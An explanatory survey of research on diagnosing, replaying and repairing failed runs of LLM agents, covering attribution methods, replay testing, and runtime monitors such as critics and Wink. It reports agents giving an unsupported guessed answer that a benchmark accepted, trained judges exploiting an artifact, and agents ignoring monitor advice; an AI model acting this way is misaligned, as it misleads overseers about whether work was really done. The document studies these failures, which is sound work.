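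Inserted errors can leave traces that natural ones don't. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that, in runs of ALFAgent, an agent that plays a text game, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the faulty step. Judges trained on labels from these runs learned to look for the stopping point. Even one with 1.5 billion parameters scored 99.7–100%, about 41 points above GPT-4.1. When the researchers added reasoning after the faulty step without changing the error, the trained judges' scores fell by 31 to 99 points.

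That result makes high scores on the new benchmark hard to interpret. *CoEvo-RSI* calls attribution on its single-agent runs nearly saturated and leaves them out, testing only on 1,750 runs by teams of agents. The ALFAgent runs show that a judge can score near 100% on single-agent runs without finding the error, so a high score there is not necessarily good news for the shop. Until someone repeats the audit on the other single-agent runs, the original benchmark's natural failures are the better guide, though there are few of them.

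### Methods for finding the step

The main difficulty is that the original mistake often looks more reasonable than the steps that follow it. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues describe a run in which a wrong click at step 12 opened an irrelevant page, and the agent spent later steps trying to recover. Those failed attempts look worse than the click, so a judge that scores each step separately will tend to identify a later step as the cause.

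One remedy is to check the log against rules from outside it. Microsoft's AgentRx turns tool definitions and policies into executable constraints, which are small programs that test whether a step obeyed a rule. It runs the relevant constraints on each step and records any violations with the evidence for them. A language model then reads this record and names the first critical failure. Microsoft's researchers labelled 115 failed runs from three domains to test it. *Systematic debugging for AI agents* reports that AgentRx located the failure 23.6 percentage points more often than prompting alone and identified its root cause 22.9 points more often.

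In the refund run, the benefit would depend on which policy the constraints came from. A constraint built from the 30-day policy would flag the payment at step 9, while one requiring every policy page to be current would flag step 3. If AgentRx built its constraints from the outdated page, it would find no violation.

*FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also uses an outside expectation, but gets it from a language model. The model first describes how the task should go, given only the task, the agents' roles, the tools and the wrong final output. *FALAT* withholds the intermediate steps at this stage because a run can be consistent from start to finish and still rest on an early error, as the refund run does.

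FALAT then summarises the log at three levels of detail and collects suspicious steps, such as those where an agent ignored a tool error or departed from the expected course. It labels how each suspicious step relates to earlier ones. A step may build on an earlier result, repeat it, correct it, ignore it or introduce a new error, and some results contribute nothing to later steps. These labels let FALAT discard errors that the agents later corrected and trace inherited errors back to their source. It keeps at most three candidates, assesses whether correcting each one would have produced the expected result, and finally rechecks the steps around the one it chooses.

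FALAT's best step accuracy on Who&When was 46.0% on the algorithm-generated runs and 29.1% on the hand-crafted ones. A competing method that also traces causes reached 37.3% and 17.0% with the same underlying models. In the refund case, FALAT would probably trace steps 4 to 8 back to step 3. It would still need evidence that the page opened at step 3 was wrong, and the log contains none unless the page carried a date.

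Another approach is to train a model specifically for attribution, which requires thousands of labelled failures. People would take a very long time to produce these, so *AgenTracer* generates the labels automatically, partly by replaying failed runs with corrections and partly by inserting errors into successful ones. It then uses them to train an 8-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) puts the training set at about 2,500 labelled failures. The trained model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025, by up to 18.18% on Who&When. However, the ALFAgent audit gives a reason to check what any model trained on inserted errors has learned.

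Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues avoid step labels during training. Their method, SOAP, needs only a collection of runs known to have failed. It passes every step through an open model and records the internal activations. Most steps even in a failed run are ordinary, so the main patterns in these activations describe ordinary behaviour, and SOAP gives a high error score to steps that fit selected patterns poorly. It then measures how much attention the model pays to each earlier step when it reads a later one, and uses this to pass suspicion backwards:

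new score of step i = S(i) + γB(i).

Here S(i) is the step's own error score, B(i) is the average score of the later steps, weighted by how strongly each depends on step i, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a wrong click scores 3, and the run ends with a failed retry that depends on the click and scores 4. With γ = 0.5, the click's score rises to 5, while the retry's score stays at 4 because no later step depends on it.

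With a 9-billion-parameter model, SOAP found the step that caused the failure in 47.6% of the algorithm-generated runs and 34.5% of the hand-crafted ones. The best competing method using the same model reached 39.7% and 21.8%. SOAP still needs some labels, since Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used a labelled fifth of the runs to choose its settings. It also depends on mistakes looking unusual, so it could miss a mistake by an agent that opens a policy page and applies it carefully, because those steps look normal.

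*AgentDebugX and the Closed-Loop Debugging Gap* (2026) describes AgentDebugX, an open-source toolkit from July 2026 that puts more work into each diagnosis. Fixed rules first catch mechanical failures such as malformed tool calls and endless loops, and a language model examines what the rules can't classify. A procedure called DeepDebug then reads the whole log and picks one step as the first suspect. It searches independently for a second suspect by following handoffs between agents backwards from the visible failure or, with a single agent, by repeatedly halving the log. If the two suspects differ, DeepDebug compares them, along with the inputs and later effects of each. It outputs the step it identifies as the cause, an explanation, quoted evidence and one suggested fix.

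*AgentDebugX* reports that DeepDebug identified both the right agent and the right step in 53 Who&When runs (28.8%), compared with 40 (21.7%) for the best method that reads the log once. DeepDebug used about 1.6 times as many tokens. AgentDebugX also used the diagnoses to retry 73 failed tasks from GAIA, a collection of questions that require web search and other tools. It repaired 13 in one rerun, while three self-correction methods repaired between 4 and 6.

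DeepDebug's result came from a model with 9 billion parameters. GPT-5.6 Terra found the step that caused the failure considerably more often with a single prompt. The comparison is rough because the test runs differ, but a company that can afford a leading model should probably try a simple prompt before building an elaborate procedure around a small model.

### Whether a failure has one root cause

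All these accuracy figures assume that each failed run has one right answer. But reasonable engineers could disagree about which correction matters most in the refund run. One might blame the search at step 3, and another the failure to check the page's date before paying. If the annotators agreed with the first engineer, a method that picks the second engineer's step scores zero on that run.

Finding the cause is harder when one run contains two mistakes. Suppose the agent had also misread the delivery date and thought the coat arrived 20 days ago. Correcting only the policy error would leave a 20-day-old purchase under a 30-day limit, so the agent would still pay. Correcting only the date would leave a 45-day-old purchase under a 60-day limit, and the agent would pay again, so the shop has to correct both. Rafi and colleagues allow for several decisive steps by looking for the smallest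 set of steps whose correction would make the run succeed. But changing step 9 alone, so that the agent refuses payment, would also make the run succeed, so the smallest set would contain neither of the two mistakes.

*Who&When Pro* largely avoids this difficulty because it inserts one error into a run that otherwise succeeded. Natural failures may contain more than one error. *CUADebug* (2026) studied agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing, and let them try again after a diagnosis. With one diagnostic method, the agent fixed the original error in 65 cases but made a new one in 40 of them. With another, it fixed the original error in 67 cases and made a new one in 43 of them. Some of these new errors may be due to chance, or may lie in a part of the task that the first run never reached. Either way, correcting the diagnosed step was often not enough. A diagnosis can also be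 wrong, as when *DoVer* (2025) had an agent carry out the suggested correction and the run still failed.

Developers often argue that they don't need to find the exact step, and two results partly support this. *AgentDebug* found the labelled step 17% more often than the strongest competing method, and its feedback raised agents' success on three sets of tasks by a relative 26%. AgentDebugX repaired more tasks than its competitors, although its underlying method misses the exact answer in most Who&When runs. The support is only partial because agents sometimes succeed on a second attempt whatever feedback they receive.

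The usefulness of an approximate answer depends on its explanation. If a diagnosis named step 9 and explained that the agent had relied on a 60-day limit, an engineer would soon find the outdated page. A diagnosis that named step 4, where the agent looked up the order, would be closer to the labelled answer, but an engineer might spend an afternoon checking the order database. Step accuracy counts both diagnoses as equally wrong, and it gives full credit to a correct step number with a misleading explanation.

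### Acting on an uncertain diagnosis

Automated systems answer broad questions about the cause of a failure more reliably than they identify the step responsible. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes AutoTriage, a system that decides whether a software task failed because of the agent or because of a defect in the task itself. Its best version, which can run code and tests while it investigates, reached 0.833 agreement with human labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The human annotators' agreement with one another was 0.929. Weaker models too often blamed the task when the agent was at fault. A company could use such a system to send each failure to the right team before anyone knows which step caused it.

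Chen and colleagues, cited by Zheng and colleagues, found that access to complete execution traces can substantially improve failure attribution. An owner who leaves message content out of the logs therefore makes failures harder to explain as well as to notice.

When a fault keeps recurring, the shop may be able to find the cause by comparing many runs, without diagnosing any one of them. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026) describes a method called FAMAS, which ranks agents by how often they appear in failed runs compared with successful ones, as Pinpoint did earlier for the components of web services. The shop could rank documents the same way. If 38 of the week's 40 wrong refunds involved the same policy page, and correct refusals of late returns almost never did, that page would be the first thing to check.

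The second condition for self-repair, locating the cause, is therefore only partly met. Current systems can give an engineer a short list of suspect steps, but they are wrong too often to guide automatic edits to the shop's documents. A failure that happens only once is the hardest case, because there are no similar runs to compare it with, and on long logs the best models still name the wrong step more often than the right one. Even when the root cause is known, Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, existing multi-agent systems largely lack the means to turn it into a change in how the system works.

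## Telling a repair from a lucky second attempt

Suppose the shop tells its agent to be more careful with refunds and runs the coat request again, and this time the agent refuses the refund. The new instruction may have worked, or the search at step 3 may have happened to return the current policy.

If a fresh attempt succeeds with probability q, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

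1 − (1 − q)^k.

A task that succeeds on 10% of fresh attempts will succeed at least once in three attempts 27% of the time, even if nothing has been fixed. Likewise, if an engineer makes ten useless changes to an agent and reruns that task once after each, there is a 65% chance that at least one change will appear to work.

Companies also tend to retry only the runs that failed, which makes any change look effective. If an agent normally succeeds at a task 60% of the time, 60% of its failed runs will succeed on a single rerun, and whatever the engineer changed in between will seem to have fixed them.

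Developers can reduce the randomness by setting the model's temperature, which controls how often it picks less likely tokens, to zero. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, did this with three multi-agent systems working on web tasks, but the results still varied. They repeated 54 successful runs three times each with the same settings. Of the 162 repeats, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 runs had at least one failed repeat. Changes in the web pages may explain some of this variation, as may differences in how the provider's servers handle each request.

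### Replaying a run up to a chosen step

A rerun samples every step again, so a different result could come from any of them. Replay keeps the early steps as they were. SymTrace, the system that Luan and colleagues built for this, works as follows:

1. During the original run, it records every request to a model or tool, the reply, and the order in which they occurred. It also saves the task, the starting state and the settings.
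2. To replay the run, it restarts the agent system from that starting state and intercepts each request before it reaches the model or tool.
3. It compares the request's position and content with the recorded one. If they match, it returns the recorded reply. If they don't, the replay stops.
4. At the chosen step, it adds a repair instruction to the request and sends it to the live model. Everything after that runs live.

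To test step 3 of the refund run, the shop would replay steps 1 and 2, then let the agent search again with an instruction to check the date of any policy it opens. If the agent now finds the 30-day limit, the shop at least knows that the first two steps didn't change.

Replaying a tool's recorded reply doesn't repeat the action the tool took. Suppose the agent had opened a return case in the order system at step 2. Replay would give it the old confirmation and case number, but a fresh test copy of the order system would contain no such case. A later step that looked up the case would fail for a reason unrelated to the repair. The shop would have to restore a copy of the system from that moment, or reset the copy and repeat the write. It would also need a test version of the payment tool, because running step 9 live could pay the customer twice. Luan and colleagues kept all their failures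 in the experiment whether or not they depended on outside state, so some of their replays may have gone wrong in this way.

The live part of a replay is still random. In one of Luan and colleagues' cases, three replays were identical up to the chosen step and then produced three different unsupported answers. In another, Wikipedia had answered the original request but rejected the replayed one because it had received too many requests. One successful replay is therefore still only one sample of a random process, although less can vary than in a full rerun.

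Replay also can't test some kinds of fixes. The recorded requests include the agent's instructions, so if the shop rewrote those instructions, SymTrace would find a mismatch at the first model request and stop. The shop could still use replay to test deleting the outdated page, because the search at step 3 would run live against the corrected documents.

### The SymFail experiment

Luan and colleagues ran AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One, three frameworks for building teams of agents, on the same 200 web tasks. Of the 600 runs, 536 failed, and these make up the SymFail dataset. Three people independently marked the earliest step in each of these runs where someone could have acted on the error, and a fourth made the final decision. The first three agreed on the step in 74% of the runs.

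The first experiment tested how often the same failure came back when nobody tried to fix it. It recurred in 67.97% of full reruns and in 80.78% of replays that ran live from the marked step. In 41.42% of cases with full reruns and 52.43% with replays, it recurred in all three attempts. An engineer who tests a fix with one full rerun will therefore find the original failure gone about a third of the time, even if the fix does nothing.

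Replay would probably help more on longer runs. In 71% of the cases, SymTrace could reuse only two or three recorded events before the marked step, and in those cases it reproduced the failure 9.8 percentage points more often than a rerun did. Where it could reuse nine or more, the gain was 25.7 points. A language model judged whether two failures were the same. Humans checked 72 of its judgements and found five that were definitely wrong, all of them genuine reproductions that the model had missed.

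The second experiment compared ways of repairing the failures:

| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired | Share of 536 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rerun without guidance | 3 | 37 | 6.90% |
| Full rerun with self-reflection | 3 | 23 | 4.29% |
| Full rerun with a critic's advice | 3 | 20 | 3.73% |
| Replay with a generic instruction at a random step | 1 | 20 | 3.73% |
| Replay with a generic instruction at the last step | 1 | 7 | 1.31% |
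| Replay with a targeted instruction at a suspicious step | 1 | 108 | 20.15% |

The self-reflection method gave the agents their failed answer and asked them to consider what might be wrong before starting again. The critic method added fixed advice to check assumptions and evidence. Neither gave the agents the trajectory of the failed run, so this was a weak test of feedback. Both did slightly worse than a plain rerun, but the differences could be due to chance.

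The targeted method uses fixed rules to look for symptoms at each step, such as a repeated action, an unresolved error, or an answer with no tool result to support it. A language model then confirms or rejects each symptom. SymTrace replays the run up to the first step whose combined score passes a threshold, then adds an instruction listing the symptoms and the evidence for them. The method has no access to the correct answer.

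The random-step result suggests that a second chance partway through a run isn't enough to explain the 20.15%. But the targeted method differs from the random one in both the step it chooses and the instruction it gives, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences. Luan and colleagues also didn't measure how often a run would have succeeded from the suspicious step with no instruction, so some of the 108 successes may have been luck.

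The full reruns may also have been unusually weak. Their prompt asked for only the final answer and a short note on what evidence would be needed. With CrewAI, plain reruns failed to repair 177 cases. At three attempts each, those cases account for 531 attempts, but the log contains only 254 API calls for that method. Either many calls were not logged or many attempts ended without making one. All the systems ran on the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the ranking could differ with another model.

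One case shows why a correct answer is weak evidence of a repair. The task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023. CrewAI failed because the weather pages loaded their data dynamically, so the text it extracted didn't include the observations. The self-reflection and critic reruns both ended with a statement that the answer couldn't be determined, and both counted as failures. The plain rerun produced an answer of 30%, which the benchmark accepted, along with a note that the figure was based on general historical patterns. The agent still couldn't read the pages, so it would probably have failed on a similar question about another city.

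### Testing a diagnosis by changing one step

*DoVer*, published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, tests a diagnosis by editing the failed run and rerunning it from that point. It splits the run wherever the lead agent made a new plan, because each plan may have failed for its own reason. For each part, a language model suggests which step was at fault and rewrites either the plan or the lead agent's instruction to another agent. The system then restores a saved checkpoint, makes the edit and continues the run live. It does this three times for each edit. DoVer counts a diagnosis as validated if at least two of the three runs succeed, and as refuted if the agents carry out the edit in at least two runs but make little or no progress.

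| Task set | Edited runs that succeeded | Diagnoses validated | Diagnoses refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench questions | 17.6% | 15.3% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA questions, all levels | 17.6% | 16.2% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA questions, easiest level | 27.5% | 34.9% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| School mathematics | 49.0% | not measured | not measured | not measured |

The remaining diagnoses were partly validated, meaning the edit brought the run closer to success. Many were inconclusive because the agents couldn't carry out the edit. In one case, DoVer told the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for that and scrolled down one page. Guided by the failed edits, the researchers added a scrolling tool and improved the handling of PDF files, after which DoVer solved three cases that had been inconclusive.

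DoVer compares the edited runs with the original failure, not with fresh unedited runs from the same checkpoint. How much this matters depends on how often the agent would have recovered without the edit. A useless edit will pass the two-out-of-three test about 3% of the time if the agent recovers in 10% of unedited runs, and 50% of the time if it recovers in half of them.

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) uses a more lenient test. For nearly every step of a failed run, it asks a language model for three small corrections. A step counts as a cause if at least one of its corrections turns the failure into a success. A run of ten steps gets up to 27 tries. If each try had an independent 10% chance of succeeding by luck, the method would find a "cause" in 94% of runs with 27 tries.

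CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%) across four benchmarks. The rate was 52.4% on school mathematics, 41.2% on short programming tasks, 44.5% on medical browsing and 21.9% on difficult web questions. The totals are slightly uncertain because the programming results list 523 successes and 488 failures among only 947 problems.

The system ran the corrected code for programming tasks, but it never ran the repairs for the two browsing benchmarks. Instead, a language model predicted whether each corrected run would have succeeded. Bonagiri and colleagues checked 30 of the browsing repairs on each benchmark by hand and lowered the rates to 38.4% for medical browsing and 19.9% for the web questions.

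The model that wrote the corrections also saw the right answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. With the answer, the method repaired about 22% of failures on the difficult web questions, and without it that rate fell by 21 percentage points. Live customer requests don't come with a right answer. In mathematics, the repairs only restored the accuracy the model had without the detailed step-by-step records that CausalFlow needs. Those records reduced accuracy from 88.1% to 75.0%, and the repairs brought it back to 88.1%.

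### Subtracting the successes that would have happened anyway

Medical trials compare a drug with a placebo because some patients recover without treatment. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, apply the same idea to agents. They restore a failed run to the moment before a chosen step, replace the agent's action, and let the same agent continue five times. They then restore the same moment, repeat the agent's original action, and let it continue another five times. The score is

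net gain = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action.

If the shop's agent refused the refund in four of five continuations after opening the current policy, but also in three of five after opening the outdated one, the net gain would be only 20 percentage points. Someone who counted only the successes after the repair would credit it with 80%.

Their test environment is a simulated online retailer whose tasks resemble the coat refund. In one type of task, a customer asks for compensation for a late delivery, and the agent has to find the current policy when an outdated one is also on file. Ordinary code checks the final refunds to the cent, and the environment can restore any earlier state exactly. To exclude flukes, Canale and Soulis kept a failure only if the agent failed at least two of three new attempts at the task and recovered in no more than 20% of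 the continuations that kept its original action. This left 62 failures, with an average recovery rate of 3.5%.

Thirteen models then read each failed run and proposed one replacement action. They were told that the run had failed but not why, and they couldn't pass written advice to the agent. Grok 4.7 had the highest net gain, at 51.3 percentage points, but the differences between models were too small to rank them. For five of the failures, no model found a repair. The agents rarely recovered by themselves, so most of the gain must come from the new actions.

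This is the best evidence here that a model can find an effective correction without seeing the right answer. It comes from a simulated shop, where the agents ran on small models and the failures were chosen because they recurred. A high score also doesn't mean the model found the original mistake, since correcting a later step can work just as well.

### Choosing a repair for a different model

A company might want a stronger model to choose repairs for a cheaper agent. In *Repairs for Whom?*, Liao and Liang (2026) measured how well this works. They prepared a set of replacement actions at several steps of each failed run. They chose the replacement that led to the most improvement when the agent itself continued from it, and made a separate choice using a different model's continuations. They then tested both choices on the original agent, in continuations that had not been used to make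 either choice, and scored them by net gain.

The main agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. In ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, using the agent's own continuations to choose the repair raised its chance of success by 0.71 compared with choosing at random. Using continuations from the larger Qwen2.5-14B instead lost 0.25 of that gain. In WebShop, a simulated online store, the larger model lost 0.07 of a possible gain of 0.16, measured in reward from 0 to 1. Running more continuations with the larger model barely helped, and twenty per candidate worked no better than one or two of the agent's own.

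The larger model often chose poor repairs for the small model because it didn't need the same help. In one run, the small model's best repair was to go to the fridge at the first step. The larger model succeeded from that step without the repair, so its continuations showed no benefit from it, and it chose going to the fridge at step 20 instead. Liao and Liang also found runs where each model did better with the repair that was worse for the other.

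An updated version of the same agent was an even poorer substitute. After one round of training on successful repairs, the new version's continuations lost 0.55–0.60 when used to choose repairs for the old one. The new version also no longer needed a repair in 73–82% of the places where the old one had. A company that changes its model should therefore retest its existing repairs, since some may have become unnecessary.

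Some choices do carry over between models. When Liao and Liang held the step constant and asked only which action was best, other models usually agreed with the small agent in ALFWorld, and their choices worked about as well as its own. One action was often good for every model. In WebShop, where this was less common, the other models' choices worked noticeably less well. In the refund case, opening the current policy would probably help any model, but whether the shop should intervene at step 3 or step 9 may depend on which model it uses.

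Liao and Liang also applied the acceptance tests from DoVer and CausalFlow to the agent's own continuations. These tests did much worse than picking the candidate with the highest net gain, because they accept any repair that passes without comparing it with the others. Picking by net gain need not take much computation, since three continuations per candidate came within 0.02 of the result with five in the main ALFWorld test.

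A second model can still suggest repairs. In DoVer, replacing GPT-4o with the open model Qwen3-32B as the source of edits lowered the success rate only from 17.6% to 16.9%, while the agents still ran on GPT-4o. In Canale and Soulis's experiment, the models that proposed actions also differed from most of the agents they were helping. But the agent that will use a repair should be the one that tests it. The main uncertainty is how far this applies to leading models, because Liao and Liang repaired only agents with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

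### What a sound test must show

To test a repair, the shop should first continue the agent from step 3 several times without the change and count how often the wrong refund happens. It should then make the change and continue from step 3 the same number of times. If all five unchanged runs fail and all five changed runs succeed, luck is an unlikely explanation, because a change with no effect would produce that split less than once in 252 tests.

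The shop also needs to check why the changed runs succeeded. An agent might correctly refuse the refund because it read the 30-day policy, or it might reach the same result through a second mistake, such as misreading the delivery date, much as CrewAI did with the Chicago question. An automatic check could confirm that the agent opened the current policy and that no payment went out.

Even a convincing replay shows only that a change would have prevented the failure in one recorded run. None of the experiments above goes beyond this to show that a fault stopped causing failures in later work. To show that, the shop would have to make the lasting change, such as deleting the old page, and test it on requests that weren't used to design it. Requests to return other goods 31 to 60 days after delivery would be suitable. If the lasting change is a new instruction, replay won't work, so the shop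 would need to run complete requests many times with both the old instruction and the new one.

A repair must not break the cases that already worked. A customer who returns a coat after 20 days should still get a refund, and so should one whose purchase falls under the older policy. None of the repair rates above measures this, because the researchers applied their repairs only to runs that had failed.

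The shop has to run its working cases repeatedly before and after the change and compare failure rates, because a single new failure may have nothing to do with the repair. In Luan and colleagues' experiment, most of the successful runs failed at least once when repeated with no change. Detecting a small harm takes many runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in success from 95% to 90%, at the usual 5% significance level, the shop would need about 430 runs of each version. Replaying a single failure a few times takes far fewer, so a company could confirm that a change fixes the coat refund and miss that the agent now turns away one valid return in twenty.

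## Stopping, correcting and undoing a run in progress

A replay can show that a change would have prevented yesterday's refund, but it doesn't help the customer whose request the agent is handling now. Huo and colleagues treat correcting the current run and preventing a repeat of the mistake as separate ways to act on a diagnosis. Correcting a live run is harder in that the shop has to act before it knows whether the run will fail.

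### Five responses to an alarm

Suppose an alarm goes off at step 8 of the coat refund, just before the payment. The harness could add a warning to the text the agent reads next. This takes the least work, but the agent may ignore the warning. The harness could also roll back a step, which means cancelling the agent's last action, restoring the state before it and letting the agent choose again. Going back one step wouldn't help, because the agent would still have the 60-day limit from step 3 in its context. Restarting the task would clear the false limit, but the agent could easily open the same page again. The effects of the first attempt, such as an open return case, would also remain.

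The harness could instead take the decision away from the agent. It could hand the run to an employee, who would need a few minutes to read it and could look up the current policy. Or it could stop the run, which prevents the payment but leaves the customer without an answer and the return half processed. Each response does some harm when the alarm is false, and most of the alarms from the shop's detector were false.

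### When intervention helps

To find out whether an intervention is worthwhile, the shop could run the same tasks with it switched off and then with it switched on. Let p be the share of tasks that fail without the intervention. The recovery rate r is the share of those failures that become successes when it is on. The disruption rate d is the share of the original successes that become failures. The success rate changes by

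p·r − (1 − p)·d.

The first term counts the tasks gained and the second counts the tasks lost. The gains are larger when p·r > (1 − p)·d, which rearranges to

p > d / (r + d).

An intervention therefore helps only if the agent fails often enough. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, recommend measuring all three quantities on 50 to 100 tasks before deployment. Their pilot used 50 tasks from ALFWorld, the text game about household tasks, and an agent built on the small model Qwen-3-8B. They estimated r at about 12% and d at about 56%, so the threshold failure rate was 0.56 / 0.68, or about 82%. The agent failed 89% of the time, so the formula gives a gain of a little under 5 percentage points.

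With the same rates, an agent that fails on only 10% of tasks would gain 0.1 × 0.12, or 1.2 percentage points, and lose 0.9 × 0.56, or 50.4 points. Its success rate would fall from 90% to about 41%.

That calculation illustrates the formula and isn't a forecast for a real agent. The disruption rate d includes tasks that would change from success to failure on a second run even without an intervention. An agent that succeeded on a random tenth of its attempts would have a d of about 90% with no monitor. A reliable agent has fewer of these accidental failures, so its d would probably be well below 56%. The shop could measure the accidental changes by running the unmonitored agent twice.

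A pilot is also more reliable for predicting whether an intervention will help than how much it will help. In the full ALFWorld test, the same agent failed 94% of the time. At that failure rate, the pilot's rates would imply a gain of about 8 points, but the best method gained 2.8. The pilot's estimate of d came from very few runs, because an agent with an 11% success rate completes only five or six of 50 tasks.

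For the shop, false alarms matter most. Its detector flagged 180 failing runs and 490 good ones out of 10,000. If warnings saved 30% of the failing runs they interrupted and spoiled 20% of the good ones, they would save 54 runs and spoil 98. With r at 27% and d at 1%, the formula gives a threshold of 3.6%. The shop's agent fails only 2% of the time. The warnings would break even if they spoiled 11% of the good runs they interrupted.

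### An accurate critic that made agents worse

Vasudev and colleagues trained a small model, the critic, on steps from earlier runs to predict failure, and used it to decide when to intervene. Its AUROC, the chance of scoring a failure as riskier than a success, was 0.94. When the critic put the chance of failure above 60%, the harness either rolled back the agent's last action or kept it and added a warning, up to three times per run. The researchers tested both methods with the critic's raw scores and with scores adjusted for overconfidence, which made four variants.

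They tested three models on 100 HotPotQA questions (which require facts from several articles), 30 GAIA questions and 202 ALFWorld tasks, and ran each setting two or three times.

| Tasks | Model | Success without intervention | Success with the four variants | Change with the best variant (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% | −2.3 |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% | 0.0 |
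| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% | −25.5 |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% | −4.4 |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% | −3.3 |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% | −30.0 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% | +2.8 |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% | +1.1 |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% | +0.5 |

No variant beat the unassisted agent on HotPotQA or GAIA. The gains on ALFWorld were all smaller than 4 points, the smallest difference the experiment could reliably detect, although the 2.8-point gain was statistically significant. The losses with MiniMax were far too large to be due to chance.

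The harm came from interrupting agents that already had the right answer. Every task that went from success to failure was one that the unassisted agent had completed within its first two steps. One question was which star of *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. The agent had the answer, but the critic intervened at once and the agent began a web search. The search triggered another intervention, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. On HotPotQA, the share of MiniMax runs that ended with no answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%. Vasudev and colleagues suggest blocking interventions in the first two steps. The shop's agent needs nine steps for a refund, so it is less exposed to this problem.

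The critic's timing was hardly better than random. With Qwen on HotPotQA, success was 51% when the critic chose when to intervene and 49% when the harness intervened equally often at random moments. Raising the critic's threshold to 70% brought success to 54%, still below the 57% without intervention. Vasudev and colleagues conclude that most of the harm comes from the interruption itself. Another possible cause is that the critic's scores reflected the difficulty of the question rather than the quality of the attempt, as with other failure predictors. The critic was tested on only 21 tasks, so a high AUROC doesn't rule this out.

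Better prediction of failure would have helped only a little. If the harness had rolled back steps only in runs that were going to fail, success on HotPotQA would have risen by an estimated 4.0 to 7.7 points, depending on the model. Running each task twice and always keeping the better result would have gained 6.7 to 11.0 points, because it never disturbs a run in progress. But picking the better result requires knowing the right answer, and the shop couldn't run a refund twice without holding back both payments.

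The formula itself is simple arithmetic, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that these interventions did harm. The paper's appendix lists 66 recoveries and 31 disruptions for Qwen on HotPotQA and GAIA combined. Those counts would mean that intervention helped, but success fell on both benchmarks, so they can't explain the results in the table.

The interventions were also crude. The agent received a warning that its action might lead to failure and a request to reconsider, with no explanation of what was wrong. When a model wrote a more detailed warning, Qwen's success rate on HotPotQA rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, but MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. The models were modest by late-2026 standards, and stronger ones may handle interruptions better. Stronger models also fail less often, so there are fewer failures for an intervention to prevent.

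### Correcting a mistake that has already happened

A monitor can wait for the agent to do something visibly wrong and then tell it what to change. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan et al., 2026) describes such a system at Meta, where it runs alongside a coding agent that thousands of the company's developers use. The system looks for agents that depart from the developer's instructions, get stuck in loops or keep calling a tool incorrectly. In a sample of about 42,800 runs from before Wink was in use, automatic classifiers found at least one of these problems in 29%.

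With Wink, the harness sends the trajectory to a second model every few steps, and this model reads it while the agent keeps working. If the second model finds a problem, the harness adds specific advice to the agent's context after the agent's next action. In one run, a developer had asked for a thorough review with a particular tool, but the agent started reading the code itself. The advice named the right tool and setting, and the agent then used that tool.

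Nanda and colleagues report recovery in 91% of runs with one intervention and 79% of runs with several. A language model judged a run to have recovered if the same problem didn't return in the next 15 steps and the agent made progress, so the code in a recovered run could still be wrong. The figures also don't measure how many agents would have recovered by themselves, and the researchers noticed some that had already done so before late advice arrived.

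The controlled comparisons found much smaller effects. In one, Wink checked two groups of runs but gave advice in only one. It found a problem in 15.1% of checks in the group that received advice and 18.6% in the other. In another trial, Meta switched Wink on for half of its traffic for 15 days. That half had 4.2% fewer failed tool calls, used 5.3% fewer tokens and needed 4.2% fewer interventions from engineers. These are relative changes. For example, the share of tool calls that failed went from 5.29% to 5.07%.

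The trial didn't measure whether more tasks ended in correct code. An agent that gave up early would also use fewer tokens and need less help. In the failed recoveries that Nanda and colleagues examined, the agent stopped too early in 22% of cases and ignored the advice in another 37%. Wink is the best evidence here that a company can correct agents during real work, but it suggests the benefit is small.

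Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured success directly in *AgentTether*. Their system diagnoses a failed run, restarts the task with advice based on the diagnosis, and can remind the agent of that advice during the rerun. When the agent received the advice only once, without reminders, 29% of reruns had broken it by step 5 and more than half by step 13.

The harness adds a reminder when the agent repeats a call, drifts from the advice, attempts an unexpected destructive action, or nears the end of the run without making a required correction. It spaces the reminders out and mostly stops sending them once the agent has made the corrections.

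Zhao and colleagues tried this on 123 customer-service tasks that an agent running on Qwen3.7-max had failed once. Each method had up to three more attempts:

| Method | Retail (26 tasks) | Airline (14 tasks) | Banking (83 tasks) | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retry | 23 | 8 | 22 | 43% |
| The agent's own reflections on its failure | 23 | 10 | 22 | 45% |
| AgentTether's advice at the start | 24 | 11 | 39 | 60% |
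| Advice at the start and reminders | 25 | 11 | 49 | 69% |

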